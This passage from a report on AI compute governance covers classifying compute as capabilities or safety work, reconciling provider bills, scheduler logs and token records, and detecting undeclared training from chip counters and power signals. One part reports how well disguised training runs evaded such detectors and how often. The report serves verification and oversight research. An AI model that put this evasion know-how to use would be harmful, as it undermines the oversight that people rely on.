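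Safety research that also improves capability is the hardest to classify because it fits both categories. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also make the model a better worker. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities. Their wording is not fully consistent, because they define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects" but allow non-capabilities R&D to have "minimal" effects. Almost all research on a model teaches its developers something, so "any" would put nearly all safety research in the capabilities category. An auditor would need to know how large an effect can be and still count as minimal.

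Dean and Larsen accept that there are many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to greatly improve capabilities. That standard is sensible for preventing evasion, but two companies could meet it with different definitions, and their figures would not be comparable. It would help to report research that fits both categories on a separate line. An overseer could count the whole line against a limit, and readers could still see that the company was doing this research.

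### How one job can change the result

Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's "after" column uses 5% of its compute to teach a model to check its own reasoning. The company could call this capabilities research, because the model will make fewer mistakes, or safety research, because its reasoning will be easier to trust.

| Use | Job counted as capabilities | Job counted as safety |
|---|---|---|
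| Serving customers | 51% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 1% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 11% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 19% | 14% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 11% | 16% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total for capabilities | 20% | 15% |

Dean and Larsen discuss a 15% cap on capabilities. The company exceeds that cap by five percentage points under the first label but complies under the second, which also makes its non-capabilities R&D appear to have grown by almost half.

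In the "before" column, the same relabelling would reduce the capabilities total from 66% to 61%, a cut of less than a tenth. After the shift, it reduces the total by a quarter. A definition good enough for a first voluntary report may therefore be too loose once a company has to meet a tight cap. Chan and colleagues' scheme would count the job as post-training whatever the company called it. Their figures are harder to manipulate in this way, but they also could not show whether the company had met the cap.

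### Few categories or many

Using fewer categories leaves less room for dispute about where a job belongs. With only two, an auditor has one boundary to check and needs to look closely only at jobs near it. With seven, a job could fall between any of 21 pairs of categories, although many of those pairs are unlikely to be confused. Broad categories are also easier to compare across companies, which, as Chan and colleagues warn, organise their research differently. One company may classify work as mid-training that another classifies as post-training, but the work is clearly R&D in either case.

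Companies will also resist publishing fine detail. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productive its research is. They note that many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

The main argument for finer categories is that broad ones can hide the shifts overseers most want to see. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety can come from either of the other two. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety research more time. A report that separated only capability research from everything else would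 show the second transfer but not the first.

In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast, but it suggests that a transfer a two-way split would miss could matter a lot. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little compared with the other rules he tested, unless safety work also advances capability. The amount of joint research therefore affects whether a fixed share is a good rule, which is another reason to report it separately.

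A company could keep fine categories in its own records and publish broader ones. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but hide opposite shifts at different companies.

The hard cases are a reason to divide VCAD's categories a little further in the public version. Customer service that feeds into training, research that affects both safety and capabilities, and internal work unrelated to safety or capabilities should each have a separate line. The confidential version could also keep rollouts and staff agents separate, so that an overseer could use those figures to track automation. If the definition of capabilities work changed, the company could use the detailed records to restate its earlier reports.

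## Attributing compute from operators' own records

To report any of these categories, a company has to match its chip-hours to particular jobs. Chan and colleagues expect that the leading developers already track their compute closely, if only to control costs, but think sorting it into categories is harder.

### The records one job leaves

Suppose a developer rents 500 H100s from a cloud provider for ten days, at $3 per chip-hour, to run coding agents for its staff.

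| Record | Usual keeper | Contents for this job |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Provider | Company name, billing address, payment details |
| Cluster allocation | Provider | Which 500 H100s, how they connect, and for how long |
| Scheduler log | Provider or developer | Each job's name, user, project, start, end and outcome |
| Chip-hours | Both | 500 × 240 = 120,000 |
| Utilisation | Both, if they measure it | 12% of peak speed |
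| Token records | Developer | 200 billion tokens, listed by account |
| Bill | Provider | 120,000 × $3 = $360,000 |

Some developers rent whole machines and run all the software on them, including the scheduler, which is the program that assigns jobs to chips. If a developer reserves the machines for ten days, the provider sees one ten-day reservation, however many jobs ran during it. The scheduler's log is often the only record that divides the reservation into jobs.

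According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can invent much of the identity information in these records but can hardly alter the hours that the provider bills. The records are therefore better evidence of how much compute a customer had than of who the customer was.

Overseers usually know who the leading developers are, but they could still miss compute that a developer's subsidiary rents under its own name. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip sellers collect the names of high-risk buyers' parent companies, subsidiaries and ultimate owners. Cloud providers could use the same information to group accounts that belong to one developer.

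### What a provider can infer without reading the data

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Only record keeping and verification help show how compute is allocated. A record keeper only has to store the data it already collects and hand it over when the law requires. A verifier also compares the records with what the customer has declared. For example, if a customer says it trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits.

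The bill sets an upper limit on any job, just as a company's total does. Even at full speed, 500 H100s could not have trained a 10^25 FLOP model in ten days. Network traffic shows which machines worked together and whether machines outside the cluster took part. Counters in the chips measure the work more exactly. In interviews with six commercial providers, Heim and colleagues found that they often collect such technical data already, to improve their services. (The next section covers how well these signals distinguish training from inference.)

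For the coding agents, a provider might infer that a large inference job had run, but it might not know whether the requests came from the developer's staff or its customers. A report that sorts compute by beneficiary therefore also needs the developer's records.

### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose a regular audit of how much compute each cloud customer receives. They designed it for a possible future rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limited what they supplied to certain customers. It has four steps:

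1. The provider compiles its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds data on utilisation or power if it has any.
2. For each customer, it calculates FLOP with the hardware formula given earlier.
3. It adds up all of the customer's jobs and checks the sum against the total chip-hours billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

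The second step is the least reliable, because Avellar and Grunewald let a provider that cannot measure utilisation assume a default. With a default of 40%, the provider would report more than three times the FLOP that the coding agents used. A report on allocation can avoid this error by reporting chip-hours instead of FLOP.

The third step can reveal jobs that are missing from the log, but it compares two records that the same provider keeps. The provider also carries out all four steps, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting whoever supplies the documents. They rate this method as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, but they did not test that rating. An outside auditor could strengthen the check by comparing the provider's bill with the developer's payments and scheduler log, since the two companies keep these records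 separately.

The audit produces one total per customer, which has the weaknesses of totals described earlier. To show allocation, the provider or the developer would have to categorize each job before adding up the hours. A six-month total can also hide changes in allocation. If a company used 80% of its compute for R&D in one quarter and 40% in the next, the report would show about 60%. Monthly figures within the same report would show the change without requiring more frequent audits.

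### Counting tokens

For inference, token records give more detail than chip-hours because they link each request to an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates per-request token accounting as "currently deployable". The four services it examines (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) all use it at scale, mainly for billing. They count input and output tokens separately, and also count tokens retrieved from a cache and the reasoning tokens a model produces before its answer.

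The rating means that the technology is in commercial use, but an overseer might not be able to trust the counts, because the company that runs the model also runs the meter. Ansari assessed each of his 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, which differed in role and capability. Token accounting was adequate against three, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two, and did not apply to the other six. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. They also cover only commercial services, so they are not evidence that companies meter their own staff in the same way.

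Even accurate token counts are a poor measure of compute. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a chip generates text for several requests at once, it reads the model's parameters from memory once per step for all of them, but reads each request's stored context separately. Suppose the parameters take up 8 gigabytes and each context takes up 0.25. Serving one request alone moves 8.25 gigabytes per token. Serving 32 together moves 8 ÷ 32 + 0.25 = 0.5 gigabytes per token. The same token can therefore require over 16 times as much data movement when demand is low as when it is high.

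Aun and colleagues prove that when requests share a chip, no measure of a single request can at once add up across requests, stay the same whatever else the chip is serving, and match the resources used exactly. In their simulation of customers sharing chips, based on measurements from three GPUs, charging a flat rate per token mispriced customers' use by a factor of 7.36. Weighting tokens by the work they required reduced the factor to 2.39, and adjusting for the number of requests served together reduced it to 1.06.

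A company can avoid most of this difficulty by measuring the use of its serving chips in chip-hours and using tokens only to divide those hours between customers and staff. The split is still imprecise if the two groups use the model differently. For instance, coding agents often work with long contexts, so staff tokens may take more compute than customer tokens.

### When the records disagree

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips for a 30-day month and drafts a report from its list of completed jobs. The draft shows 432,000 chip-hours of external inference, 60,000 of internal inference, and 128,000 of experiments and training. An auditor compares the draft with three records.

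- The provider billed 720,000 chip-hours.
- The scheduler log lists jobs that used 640,000: 432,000 for serving, 60,000 for staff agents, and 148,000 for experiments and training.
- The token records show that the serving chips produced 720 billion tokens for customers and 80 billion for staff. In the developer's own tests, one chip produces 2 million tokens per hour, so this output should have taken 360,000 and 40,000 chip-hours.

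| Comparison | Gap in chip-hours | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and scheduler log | 80,000 | Idle chips, or jobs that bypassed the scheduler | Chip activity |
| Scheduler log and draft, for experiments and training | 20,000 | Failed, cancelled or repeated jobs | Each job's outcome |
| Serving jobs and customers' tokens | 72,000 | Staff use, quiet hours or unrelated work | Accounts and requests served together |

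Chip activity data shows that 72,000 of the 80,000 chip-hours in the first gap were idle. The provider billed for them because the developer had reserved the chips. The other 8,000 were active but have no job record. Engineers may have logged in to some machines directly, or the log may have lost entries. The auditor should ask for an explanation, but a gap of about 1% is weak evidence of deception.

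The second gap arises because the developer chose to list only completed jobs, as researchers often do. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), for example, lists the chips and hours used for its reported runs, then adds that the whole project used more compute, including on failed or cancelled jobs and relaunches. The hours spent on those additional jobs belong in an allocation report because the chips were not available for anything else.

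The third gap has two parts. Staff requests produced a tenth of the tokens on the serving chips, so about a tenth of those chip-hours, or 43,200, should move to internal inference. All the tokens together account for only 400,000 of the 432,000 chip-hours. Quiet hours could explain the remaining 32,000, which the auditor can check by looking at how many requests the chips handled at once. If the chips were busy throughout the month, something else may have been running on them.

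| Use | Draft | After reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | 432,000 | 388,800 |
| Internal inference | 60,000 | 103,200 |
| Experiments and training | 128,000 | 148,000 |
| Active, no job record | – | 8,000 |
| Idle | – | 72,000 |
| Total | 620,000 | 720,000 |

Every number in the draft came from a genuine record, but R&D's share of compute used rises from 30% to 39% if all the internal inference served model development.

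Gaps in the opposite direction suggest other problems. If the scheduler log showed more chip-hours than the bill, the developer might be using its own chips, free credits or a second provider. If the tokens implied more chip-hours than the serving jobs used, another company might be hosting some of the traffic. A faster version of the serving software would produce the same gap, so the auditor should repeat the speed test before drawing a conclusion.

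### Several providers, or none

These checks are harder when a developer rents from several providers. If it serves customers at one and does research at another, each provider's records show only one of those activities. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main limit of provider records is that they don't cover compute at other providers or chips on the developer's own premises.

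Heim and colleagues are fairly confident that providers could still detect a very large training run. If a threshold is slightly above today's largest runs and the next generation of models needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's portion below the threshold. Few providers have that much capacity. However, this argument doesn't help with allocation, because even a small contract can change the shares and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use many suppliers.

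Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as financial institutions do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues caution that such sharing could raise antitrust concerns and expose commercially sensitive details. Some providers are direct rivals of the developers they supply, so it would probably be better for each provider to report separately to an auditor. The auditor could ask the developer to list every provider it pays, check the list against the developer's accounts, and ask each provider to confirm the chip-hours it supplied. When one provider rents chips from another, only one of them should report the hours.

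A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm its records. A laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which gets its compute from a parent company, may have only an internal budget instead of an invoice, and the parent can revise that budget without money leaving the company. Heim and colleagues also worry about providers with close financial ties to a developer, since both may gain from a false report. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor can also compare the company's records with its total capacity, as a later section explains.

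### What the job was for

A complete set of records can still leave a job's purpose unclear. The scheduler log may record that a user ran "eval-sweep-17" on 64 chips for nine hours, but not whether the evaluation was a safety test or a way of choosing between versions of a new model. Someone at the company has to assign the category. Records written before the job are the best evidence of its purpose, because staff didn't yet know how an auditor would use them. Chan and colleagues point out that pre-training takes months of planning and dedicated reservations, so a large run should leave plenty of earlier records, though a small experiment may leave little more than its name.

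One job can also contain two kinds of work. In some training runs that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes, two H100s trained the model while a third evaluated it. In others, the evaluations were separate jobs on one H100 each. An operator who gives each job a single category would count the evaluation compute as training in the first arrangement and as evaluation in the second, although the work was similar. Recording the purpose of each group of chips within a job would prevent this inconsistency.

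*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditors who would check whether a company's staff still understand research that AI systems carry out. These auditors would see how the company allocates research compute, along with its development plans, code changes and experiments. An auditor of compute allocation could use the same access to trace a sample of jobs and check what they were for. If a job is logged as safety research but the resulting code went into the main training software, the auditor should recheck the label.

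Reading the requests would settle some cases, such as whether a "customer" account was really the company's own, but companies delete much of the text. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers choose to have nothing retained, while Google's standard period is 90 days. By the time of a twice-yearly audit, most of the text would be gone. Companies can keep token counts and account types after deleting the text, so a reporting rule could require them to retain those records for longer.

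### Privacy

Records detailed enough to attribute compute can also reveal what people and companies are doing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud providers log all access and usage under unique user identities, and let regulators inspect the logs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a view that even requiring cloud providers to identify their customers conflicts with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that monitoring what users do at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Ansari considers the problem more serious for inference than for training, because a record of individual requests reveals much more about the people who made them.

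Governments could also misuse the access. Heim and colleagues, who support oversight through providers, mention that in 2022 the US government used a law on foreign surveillance to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

Their main reply to the privacy objection is that oversight needs to cover only the few companies that can build the most advanced models. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. Providers already hold most of the necessary records, although they would have to tell customers about the new use. They could report only suspected violations to a government rather than send it everything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another option, in which providers count chip-hours and issue warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a limit, without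 seeing the customer's data or code.

These replies are convincing for a large developer's chip-hours but weaker for token records, which come from millions of users. They also don't resolve the concern about trade secrets, since rivals could learn from a scheduler log which experiments a company is running. But an allocation report doesn't need detailed token records or scheduler logs. The auditor can examine a sample of job records at the company's offices and take away only the chip-hours in each category. For tokens, the auditor needs only the number that came from customers and the number that came from staff.

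## Telling training from inference by physical signals

A scheduler log may list a training run as customer service. An auditor can look for such errors without reading the job's data, because training and inference make chips draw power, use memory and exchange data in different patterns. Inferring the kind of job from these signals, or from records, is called workload classification.

### Why the patterns differ

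On each chip, a training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) identifies the optimiser update as the clearest sign of training. The chip spends this phase mostly moving numbers to and from memory, so its power draw briefly falls.

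When thousands of chips train one model together, they have to combine their results after every step, and each step waits for the slowest chip. The chips therefore alternate in unison between calculating and communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. In its model, a cycle takes about a second, calculation fills 55% to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. A run that draws 20 megawatts while calculating would drop to about 14 and recover roughly once a second.

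During inference, each server's power rises and falls irregularly. Customers' requests arrive at different times, the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, and reading a prompt loads a chip differently from writing the answer. Across many servers, these movements largely cancel out. If 10,000 servers each vary by 10% independently, their combined power varies by only 10% ÷ √10,000 = 0.1%. Chips in a training run are synchronised, so a 30% drop in each chip's power is a 30% drop in the total, however many chips there are.

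Training spread over several chips also produces distinctive network traffic, because the chips exchange parameter updates at every step. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) suggests that these exchanges helped its classifier recognise such training. However, the traffic counters it used cover the connection between a chip and its host computer, not the direct links between chips, so the classifier probably picked up the exchanges indirectly. A monitor on the network itself might do better, but none of the 2026 experiments described below used one.

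Total energy is less useful than the pattern of power use over time for telling training from inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it in inference, but a power meter does not measure the number of tokens, so inference on three times as many tokens could use a similar amount of energy.

Energy use is not a reliable measure even of how much computation took place, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100s to calculate how much undeclared work a power reading could leave undetected. In the worst case, the undetected work could equal 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some formats faster than others. It fell to 5.9% under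 the most restrictive assumptions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

### Chip counters, cable probes and site meters

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that early classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They were trained on data, such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, from operators who were not trying to hide their workloads. The classifiers combined a cluster's power use and network bandwidth with each machine's use of its processor cores and memory. The review, published in April 2026, found no published study of how often detection from power readings raised false alarms.

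Newer experiments have begun to fill that gap at three levels. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables supplying one chip and recorded the current 10 million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

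| Study | Signal | Hardware | Sample | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, read once a second | Nine models of Nvidia chip | 1,404 runs | 98.9% of training, 98.2% accuracy overall | 3.1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200 | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy overall | Part of the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulation | 200 five-minute recordings with a main training run and 200 without | At least 96% of training | 1% |
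| Kimpson | Current to one chip | One H200 | 23.4 hours in 62 runs | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of prohibited training | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different jobs and had different research questions. Rahman and Tajdari's result covers the widest range of hardware. Their classifier remained more than 99% accurate on chip models that were not in its training data, so a regulator might not need to build a new classifier for every chip generation. The classifier also works without access to a company's code, data or model.

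Chip counters are vulnerable because the operator controls them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge the counters on current chips (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026). They propose giving a chip timed test problems instead, but the response times show only how busy the chip is, not what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs protected counters, a signed channel for the readings and secure monitoring software before an overseer could rely on it against the hardware's owner.

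A probe on the cable avoids that problem if the auditor owns it and can prevent tampering. It requires physical access to the chips, though, and very detailed readings could expose trade secrets, since other researchers have used such signals to recover a model's design. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, so an auditor could store much less detail than the probe can record.

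Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models it had not seen before, which makes the 97% result more convincing. However, their inference samples covered only reading prompts. Serving customers also involves generating answers, which uses the chip differently.

Kimpson's later experiment suggests that such classifiers may not transfer well. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions, one trained only on ordinary jobs and one trained on disguised training as well. On Kimpson's recordings, the version trained on both labelled every window of declared prompt-reading as training. The version trained only on ordinary jobs made that mistake in 2.4% of windows, but it missed one run of hidden training completely. Both studies used the same type of H200 and a similar probe, so the differences between two real data centres could be larger.

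### Checking against a recording of declared work

Kimpson's own method builds its detector without examples of training. The verifier first records the work the operator has declared, in this case reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. An algorithm learns what those recordings look like and scores each new five-second window by how unusual it is. The verifier sets a threshold using separate recordings of declared work, then flags any window that scores above it.

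To test this as a continuous monitor, Kimpson hid short episodes of training within declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm only after flagging three windows out of five. It detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor recorded less than half an hour of text generation. It raised no alarms in that time, but the 95% upper limit on its alarm rate during text generation is 6.3 an hour because the sample is so short. All the AI work used one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip. A company that serves many models under changing demand would have to record far more kinds of work.

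The method depends on clean reference recordings. If the recordings leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor will usually raise an alarm when the chip does that work. When Kimpson built a reference from text generation alone, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. A verifier would notice this and could correct it.

A contaminated reference is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss training while raising no alarms during declared work. Kimpson found that this could happen if the recordings contained training. It also happened in one test where the recordings used to set the threshold included a kind of work the algorithm had not learned, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

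A verifier therefore needs to supervise the recordings and then run known training to see whether the monitor flags it. The test should include training whose signal is close to that of the declared work, because Kimpson found that a faulty monitor could still catch an obvious case. The recordings should also span several days. In an exploratory check, a monitor using a reference made in about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

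### Finding the rhythm of a whole site

A site meter would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip, but its signal is harder to follow. A training run's rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm and 59% of those with a slight drift.

Their tracker follows the rhythm as it drifts. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in each piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

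score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A training run leaves one strong line that changes frequency slowly, so it scores highly. The best path for inference jumps between random peaks and loses points for each jump. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With averages over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because the high and low parts of a cycle largely cancelled out. One-minute averages would not show the cycle at all. The verifier should also place the meter between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's power draw for the grid.

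These simulated results are predictions about real sites. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and did not check it against measured power. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Only 200 recordings had no main training run, and 2 of them scored above the threshold. With so few recordings, the true rate could be three times as high, even within the simulation.

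In the main test, either the large training run or the inference that replaced it used 90% of the site's peak AI power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. Detecting a large undeclared run at such a site would be useful for enforcing a ban. It would be less useful at a company that openly trains models and serves customers in the same building, because the training is already known. An allocation report has to show which chips were training and for how long, so the auditor would need a separate meter for each cluster or row of machines.

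### Results against disguised training

The researchers also tested their detectors on training they had disguised, and familiar disguises were much easier to detect than new ones. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining their classifier on them. The classifier detected all the disguises it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest new ones, which were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. When the disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, which is reassuring because large runs need many chips.

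Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern. After they trained the classifier on other disguises, it caught at least 99% of training under three of the four methods they tried. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and an extra test for the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

The disguise that worked best against the site meter hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. A verifier who combined the results over a whole day would still catch 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The same test might never flag 25 of the 200 simulated runs, however long the verifier watched, because the evidence in those runs did not build up over time.

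Disguising training made it much less efficient in these experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model and found that the two most effective disguises needed 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same result. With 93% more compute, a 30-day run would take 58 days on the same chips. The extra chip-hours give an auditor another chance to detect the run. It is unclear whether the overhead would be as large for a frontier model.

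None of these experiments shows how well detection would work against the best possible disguise. The researchers could test only the disguises they had thought of, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector. A high detection rate is therefore stronger evidence that detection would catch a company mislabeling jobs than that it would catch a state determined to hide a training run.

### False alarms across many clusters

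Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when undeclared training is rare. Suppose an overseer monitors 1,000 clusters, five of which are running undeclared training. The detector catches 96% of training in each five-minute period and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Clusters | Alarms in one five-minute period | Alarms in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 5 | 5 | 1,382 |
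| No undeclared training | 995 | 10 | 2,866 |
| Total | 1,000 | 15 | 4,248 |

Only about a third of the alarms are real. If just one cluster were running undeclared training, there would be about ten false alarms for every real one. The overseer could not send inspectors after each alarm.

Combining results over time helps a lot. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues used a test that adds up the evidence from the 288 five-minute periods in a day, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The test gave false alarms on three of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. At the target rate, the overseer would get about one false alarm a day from the 995 clusters, compared with up to five real ones, which is probably few enough alarms for inspectors to follow up.

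Watching for longer helps only if false alarms are mostly random. Some kinds of ordinary work have a steady rhythm and could trigger an alarm every time. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model but have a cycle like training's, including inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of evaluations and the power controls built into chips might cause the same problem. In such cases, watching for longer would make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer, so each site needs a record of its normal rhythms.

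For an allocation report, an auditor can correct for false alarms if the error rates are known. Suppose training really uses 20% of a company's chip-hours, and the classifier has Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. It would label 98.9% of the training and 3.1% of everything else as training:

98.9% × 20% + 3.1% × 80% = 22.3%

The auditor can reverse the calculation:

(22.3% − 3.1%) ÷ (98.9% − 3.1%) = 20%

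The correction fails if the error rates differ at this company. If the classifier mislabelled 10% of the company's other work, it would report 27.8%, and the same correction would give 25.8%, almost six points too high. The auditor should therefore measure error rates on a sample of the company's jobs whose type is already known before using the classifier's figures.

### What the signals cannot reveal

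Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would miss many changes in allocation. When the company in the first section's example doubled its R&D compute, half of the increase went to experiments and training, which physical signals might show. The other half went to internal inference for model development. If the chips running this inference had previously served customers with the same model, their power draw might hardly have changed.

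None of these studies tested whether signals can reveal the purpose of inference, and we have good reason to doubt that they can. A chip performs the same kind of computation whether the model running on it is answering a customer, writing code for a researcher or undergoing a safety test. The workloads may differ, since coding agents often use long contexts and customers may be busiest at certain hours. But these differences are weak evidence of purpose, because some customers also run coding agents and some staff work at night.

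Physical signals also cannot show whether a company later trains on a model's outputs, because the power trace from generating them is the same either way. Network monitors might show a large transfer from serving machines to a training cluster, but not whether the data contained customers' conversations, synthetic examples or something unrelated.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell from inference. If one group of chips generates the model's attempts and another updates its parameters, the first group would probably look like it was running inference. A classifier could then label most of a training run's compute as inference. Regular transfers of updated parameters to the first group might help identify the run as training, but these studies did not test that either.

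Even correctly detecting a training run reveals little about its purpose. The run might produce a more capable model, adapt an existing one for a customer or make it refuse dangerous requests. It might not produce a model at all. Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that discarded every change to the parameters. Because the monitor checks for anything undeclared, its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip was doing work unrelated to AI, so an alarm is a reason to ask what the chip was doing.

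Physical signals are most useful when an auditor compares them with the scheduler log for the same chips and hours. If a job logged as serving customers shows the repeating pattern typical of training, the auditor should ask for its code and earlier planning records. If the signal matches the log, the auditor can be more confident that the job was inference, but still has to establish whether it served customers or the company's own researchers.

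## Checking declared uses against total capacity

Records and physical signals can support the label on a job, but they do not show that the company has listed every job. To test that, an auditor can compare the uses it has checked with everything the company's chips could have done in the same period. This is compute accounting, and the amount left over is the residual:

residual = total available compute − checked uses − verified idle time

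In the earlier reconciliation of a developer's records, the residual was 8,000 of 720,000 chip-hours, or about 1%. That figure holds only if every job in the scheduler log was genuine. If the auditor could not confirm jobs that used 140,000 chip-hours, the residual would rise to 148,000, or 21%. A large residual may mean the company left something out or the auditor has not finished checking.

Idle time needs a separate check because a company could claim it to explain almost any gap between declared uses and total capacity. Electricity meters on each server can show when its chips were active.

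### Three ways to estimate both sides

The total and the declared work often come in different units. Meters give chip-hours, while a job's code and data show how many operations it needed. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of utilisation, which can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). This working paper for RAND, a research organisation, examines how rival states could check each other's large AI projects. It has not been peer reviewed, and much of the equipment it describes has yet to be built. The paper offers three ways to do the accounting.

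One is to assume that the company ran its declared jobs efficiently. The auditor counts active chip-hours for the total and converts the declared work:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Another is to estimate the operations the chips performed from power draw and other measurements. The auditor then limits how many hardware FLOP the company may claim for each model FLOP:

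hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio

The last method also counts active chip-hours, but only those in which the chips' power draw or data traffic matched the pattern expected from a checked job.

Suppose that 1,000 H100s were active for ten days and their owner declares a training run of 3.2 × 10^23 model FLOP. The results might look like this:

| Method | Total | Accounted for | Unexplained |
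|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient running, at 40% utilisation | 240,000 chip-hours | 224,700 chip-hours | 6.4% |
| Measured operations, with a ratio of 1.1 | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.52 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.2% |
| Matching patterns | 240,000 chip-hours | 232,000 chip-hours | 3.3% |

The method that needs the least equipment is for the auditor to assume that declared jobs ran efficiently, but this can make an honest company look suspicious. The auditor has to assume high utilisation, because otherwise a company that ran its jobs faster than assumed would gain chip-hours that nobody counted. A company with slow software then cannot account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, and helping less efficient companies to reach that level.

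Measuring operations avoids that problem, but power draw is an unreliable guide to the number of operations, as the previous section explained. The ratio is also hard to set. A ratio of 1 leaves no room for hidden work, but an honest developer that recomputed every activation would leave a quarter of its operations unexplained. The method works better for inference, because inference normally involves no recomputation.

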